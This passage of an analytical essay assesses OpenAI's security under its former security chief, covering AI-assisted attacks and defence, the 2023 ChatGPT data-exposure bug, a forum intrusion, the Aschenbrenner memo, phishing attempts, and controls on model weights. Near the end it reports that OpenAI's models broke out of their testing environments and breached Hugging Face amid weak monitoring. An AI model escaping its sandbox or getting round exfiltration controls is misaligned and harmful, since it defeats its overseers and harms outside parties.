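Joel de la Garza, Knight's host on the podcast, objected that attackers can use the same models, running them over and over, and need to succeed only once. Knight replied, "So do we." Defenders can also search repeatedly, and they can throw out an intruder who gets in. He added that software security was already poor without AI, so defenders needed the help anyway.

He also cited OpenAI's threat reports. The company had caught state-backed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea using its models, and he said the early ones "largely weren't being that successful". He thought defenders were getting far more value from AI, and that most CISOs would agree. He said this was his opinion, and the reports could cover only what OpenAI could see, which excludes hackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

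So far, the data on attacks are mildly reassuring. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compared the number of flaws newly confirmed as exploited in each half-year with the number published. The ratio fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and it was still about 1.4% in November. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%. AI-found flaws therefore don't seem unusually dangerous, although 14 cases is a small sample and attackers often take months to exploit a flaw.

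But the low ratio doesn't show that defenders are winning, because it falls whenever researchers publish a lot of minor bugs, even if attackers are as busy as before. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous half-year, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The median time from a flaw's publication to its confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

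Google's figures are more worrying. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that the company's researchers, who count far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck does, found 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had patches. A patch shows where the old code was weak, and attackers can use a model to compare the two versions and help write an attack on anyone who hasn't updated.

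OpenAI now sounds less confident than Knight did. In August 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, warned that models could increasingly automate parts of real attacks, and urged organisations to improve their defences with "unprecedented speed" (Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*). OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* says that attackers' agents can already run long operations using open-weight models.

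Knight's reply is strongest for software that hasn't shipped. Developers can scan a private codebase before an attacker sees it, and a flaw they remove at that stage never needs a CVE or an emergency update. Aardvark's checks on new commits were designed for this, and the public counts don't include any flaws caught this way. Once the software is in use, every user has to install the fix before an attacker works out what it changed. OpenSSH's developers now release fixes more often because researchers keep finding the same bugs independently and attackers can presumably find them too. Aardvark's workflow ended with a reviewed patch, while Daybreak's also covers deploying the fix and checking that it worked.

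## How well was OpenAI protected while Knight was in charge?

OpenAI seems to have guarded its model weights more carefully than its ideas. None of the incidents reported from Knight's time involved stolen weights, but in early 2023 a hacker took details of how the company designed its technology. Some employees also complained for years that its secrets were too easy to reach. The evidence on both sides is weak, because most of the reassuring claims come from OpenAI and most of the criticism comes from anonymous sources or a researcher the company had fired.

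### The ChatGPT data exposure

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a bug, not an attack. OpenAI traced it to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a cache (a fast store that reduces lookups in the main database).

The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. Each request went out and its answer came back on the same connection, which then returned to the pool for someone else's request. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request picked it up. Usually this caused an error. But if the leftover data matched the type the server expected, the server accepted it as valid and showed one user's information to another. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that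 Monday, OpenAI had made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made these mix-ups much more likely.

For nine hours, the same bug also let some ChatGPT Plus subscribers see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI said this may have affected 1.2% of the subscribers who were active in those hours, and that full card numbers never appeared. It didn't say how many people had their details seen by someone else, but believed the number was "extremely low" because the other person had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours.

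OpenAI disclosed the payment problem in an announcement on 24 March, quoted in ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers' payment information* (2023). It apologised, contacted the affected users and published a full technical explanation. It also added a backup check that cached data belonged to the user requesting it. The lack of such a check had been a real weakness in the design, because one fault in a third-party library was enough to mix up customers' data. But the disclosure was quick and unusually detailed. It didn't include a comment from Knight.

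### The forum intrusion

OpenAI was much less open about an intrusion at around the same time. Early in 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident, and The Star reprinted it as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The two people said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

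Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the same two people, the executives reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The first point is a fair reason for not alerting customers. The second is harder to assess, because the article doesn't explain how the executives identified the hacker. They also hadn't told law enforcement, which could have tested their conclusion. The public learned of the intrusion about 15 months after the staff did.

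Knight gave the Times an interview, but neither of his published remarks dealt with the intrusion. "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT," he said, adding that the company was "on a journey" to understand the risks and become more resilient. His other remark was about recruitment. The article had raised the fear of Chinese espionage and noted that OpenAI can't legally turn people away because of their nationality. Knight came close to conceding that OpenAI had not yet solved the problem of insiders when he said the company needed "the best and brightest minds", then added, "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out."

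A smaller lapse came to light the same week. An engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app was saving users' conversations as plain text, so anyone who got into the computer could read them. Fortune (2024) reported that users downloaded the app from OpenAI's website, so it didn't have to meet Apple's security requirements. OpenAI then patched the app to encrypt the conversations.

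### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had already argued in an internal memo that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its weights or its most important algorithms, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said that the colleagues and leaders who read it mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he also sent the memo to a couple of board members. The Times identified the incident as the forum intrusion.

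Aschenbrenner said the board then pressed OpenAI's leaders about security. He said the leaders were unhappy with him for involving the board, and that human resources gave him a formal warning. Futurism reported that the memo had warned about theft by the Chinese Communist Party, and that Aschenbrenner said HR called it "racist" and "unconstructive".

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, and the immediate reason was an alleged leak. According to NDTV, he had sent a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures to three outside researchers for feedback. Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive first and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. He said that when he asked what was sensitive, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything a human brain can, by 2027 or 2028. He thought OpenAI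 had already made a similar timeline public. He also said the company explicitly told him it would have warned him instead of firing him if not for the security memo.

OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. It would probably take OpenAI's personnel records to settle which account is right.

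Whether the memo was accurate matters more for judging Knight's work. The intrusion partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a hacker apparently without government backing obtained design details. It doesn't support his warning about the weights, which the hacker never reached. Transformer's account leaves out which controls Aschenbrenner thought were missing and whether Knight was among the leaders who read the memo.

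### The phishing emails

In May 2024 an outside source told OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a hacking group suspected of being based in China, was emailing the company's employees. The group posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". An employee who opened the file inside would have seen a list of ChatGPT error messages while malware started in the background. The malware would have let the group run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy data, according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024).

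OpenAI contacted the employees it thought the group had targeted, and found that its existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached corporate accounts. The group had also emailed some employees' personal accounts. OpenAI concluded that it had blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes", but didn't explain how it could know this about personal accounts, which it doesn't run.

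OpenAI made the phishing attempt public on 9 October 2024 (Fiegerman, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, 2024), about five months after the tip. Its account doesn't quote Knight.

This is the clearest defensive success from his time, though a modest one. Filtering out malicious attachments is basic security, and OpenAI seems to have learned that the emails were part of a targeted campaign only because someone else noticed. It followed up the tip well. Its investigators examined the group's infrastructure and found ChatGPT accounts that the group was using to research vulnerabilities and debug code, and OpenAI banned them.

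### What OpenAI published about protecting weights

In the two months before the Times revealed the intrusion, OpenAI published several accounts of its security. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explained why weights are hard to protect. They are useful mainly while they are online, because customers' requests have to reach the machines that hold them and researchers need them to develop new models. This makes them harder to protect than cryptocurrency keys, which the owner can keep on a device with no internet connection. OpenAI can encrypt the weights in storage, but it has to decrypt them to run the model.

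The company proposed six measures. The most specific was to build encryption into AI chips, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached a chip and only authorised chips could decrypt them. This is a form of confidential computing, the technique Knight had hoped to fund through the grant program, and OpenAI said that early versions for GPUs were only just reaching the market. It also wanted to:

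- keep the most sensitive work off the internet, and out of reach of the cloud provider's own staff
- tighten physical security at data centres, possibly with remote "kill switches"
- develop audit standards for AI systems
- use AI for cyber defence
- keep testing all these measures and add backups in case one failed

These were mostly goals, and OpenAI said that reaching them would take research and investment.

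A month later, the company described the controls it already had, in OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Knight was one of nine contributors. A thief who had stolen a researcher's login would have faced several obstacles:

1. The sign-in system looks for unusual logins and may block them.
2. Access to storage that holds sensitive weights needs approval from more than one person, and it expires after a set time.
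3. The research network blocks all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list, so copying the files to an outside server should fail.
4. Other monitoring tools watch for intruders. OpenAI deliberately withheld the details.

OpenAI had also added GPT-4 to the access system. When employees looked for a resource, the model suggested a narrow set of permissions, so they didn't ask for more than they needed. People still checked the suggestions.

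This is a sensible design, but it has gaps. A thief could target a researcher who already had approval, or try to send the files out through an approved destination. OpenAI allowed exceptions when research required them, with other controls to compensate, but didn't say how often it made exceptions. It also said its protections for weights "may include" the measures it listed, so readers couldn't be sure that every protection applied everywhere.

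Outsiders could check very little about how well OpenAI was protected. OpenAI said that a "leading third-party security consultancy" had tested the research environment by attacking it, but it didn't name the firm or publish the findings. It was still "exploring" compliance regimes for that environment, which suggests that no auditor had yet certified it against a standard. OpenAI had good reason to keep its monitoring secret, since the details would help an intruder, but publishing a summary of the test results would have been much less risky. The bug bounty let outsiders probe OpenAI's products, but it was no substitute for an independent report on the research network.

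In March 2025 OpenAI said that SpecterOps, an outside security firm, was running continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The announcement included no results.

OpenAI had made two more claims in May 2024, in a safety update for an international AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI (2024) said that it restricted "high-value algorithmic secrets" to people who needed to know them, and that it would have to improve its security to withstand sophisticated attacks by governments. The company and Aschenbrenner agreed on at least the second point.

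### What employees told Reuters

The need-to-know claim is hard to reconcile with a Reuters story published on 3 November 2026. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease, according to AsiaOne's reprint of the story, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

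Much of the criticism was about OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that held most of its code. A monorepo makes it easier to work across a codebase but doesn't isolate projects the way separate repositories do, as Plumb explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026). Three of the five people also criticised the internal tools OpenAI used to test its AI systems, according to Radar Digital's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI responded to each complaint.

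| Complaint | OpenAI's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and the monorepo doesn't contain model weights |
| OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a determined person could find it | The company has restricted access to sensitive work |
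| Researchers' changes to internal tools did not always go through regular security reviews | The company now reviews the tools periodically |
| Management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security | OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security |

One of the five people agreed with OpenAI that it had restricted access to sensitive work. But the company's answers describe the present, while the complaints go back years, so both could be true. OpenAI's need-to-know claim was probably fair if it moved its most sensitive work out of the monorepo before May 2024 and misleading if it did so later, but the reports don't give a date.

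The safeguards OpenAI had published wouldn't have dealt with most of these complaints. Weights are files that few people need to copy, so the company can put approvals and network blocks around them. Its research ideas are spread across code, documents and conversations that many employees use every day. Someone who steals an idea still has to pay to train a model with it, which is expensive, but a foreign government or a large rival could afford to. The hacker in 2023 took this kind of information, and no control on the weights would have prevented that.

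AI has also made the monorepo riskier. Reuters' sources said it was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers in the past, whereas AI agents can now search through it. In 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the monorepo in less than 72 hours, Plumb reported. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help combine two critical vulnerabilities and take over employees' ChatGPT accounts, then stopped without reading the source code. This is good evidence about OpenAI's defences in 2026 but much weaker evidence about 2023, when attackers had no comparable AI help and OpenAI's coding agent, which the researchers used to get in, didn't exist in its current form.

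### How much of this was Knight's responsibility?

Reuters' sources blamed management's priorities. After talking with leaders, some employees believed that competition came first. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, similarly wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Radar Digital's summary doesn't mention Knight.

Still, he ran both security and IT until about mid-2025, and those departments would normally be involved in rules about who can see code or how to review internal tools. A head of security can rarely impose such rules alone, because they slow researchers down and more senior executives decide how much delay to accept. It's unclear from the reports whether Knight pushed for tighter access, accepted the arrangement or was one of the people who gave the warnings. From October 2024 he also shared the work with Stuckey.

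Other reports from 2026 cover events after Knight left. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

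The New York Times reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach with concerns that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article's opening, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no further precautions. Independent researchers also told the Times that the company had at first disregarded their reports of serious bugs. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues, according to a summary in The Straits Times' reprint under the same headline (2026).

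The employees probably sent those emails after Knight had moved to products, so he can't fairly be blamed for the replies. But the emails resemble the older complaints closely enough to make those complaints more believable, and they suggest that the pressure to release models quickly didn't depend on who ran security.

According to one of Reuters' sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI wouldn't have moved that many engineers if it had thought its defences were good enough. Some of the work may be repairs overdue since Knight's time, and some is probably a response to more capable models and attackers.

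Altman described Knight's team as world-class, according to Storyboard18's paraphrase, but this is weak evidence against any of this criticism. He was publicly thanking a departing colleague, and he ran the management that the employees were criticising. His praise is also compatible with the employees' complaints, which were mainly about the company's priorities, not the skill of its security staff. A very good team could have built the controls around the weights and still lost the argument over who should see the code.
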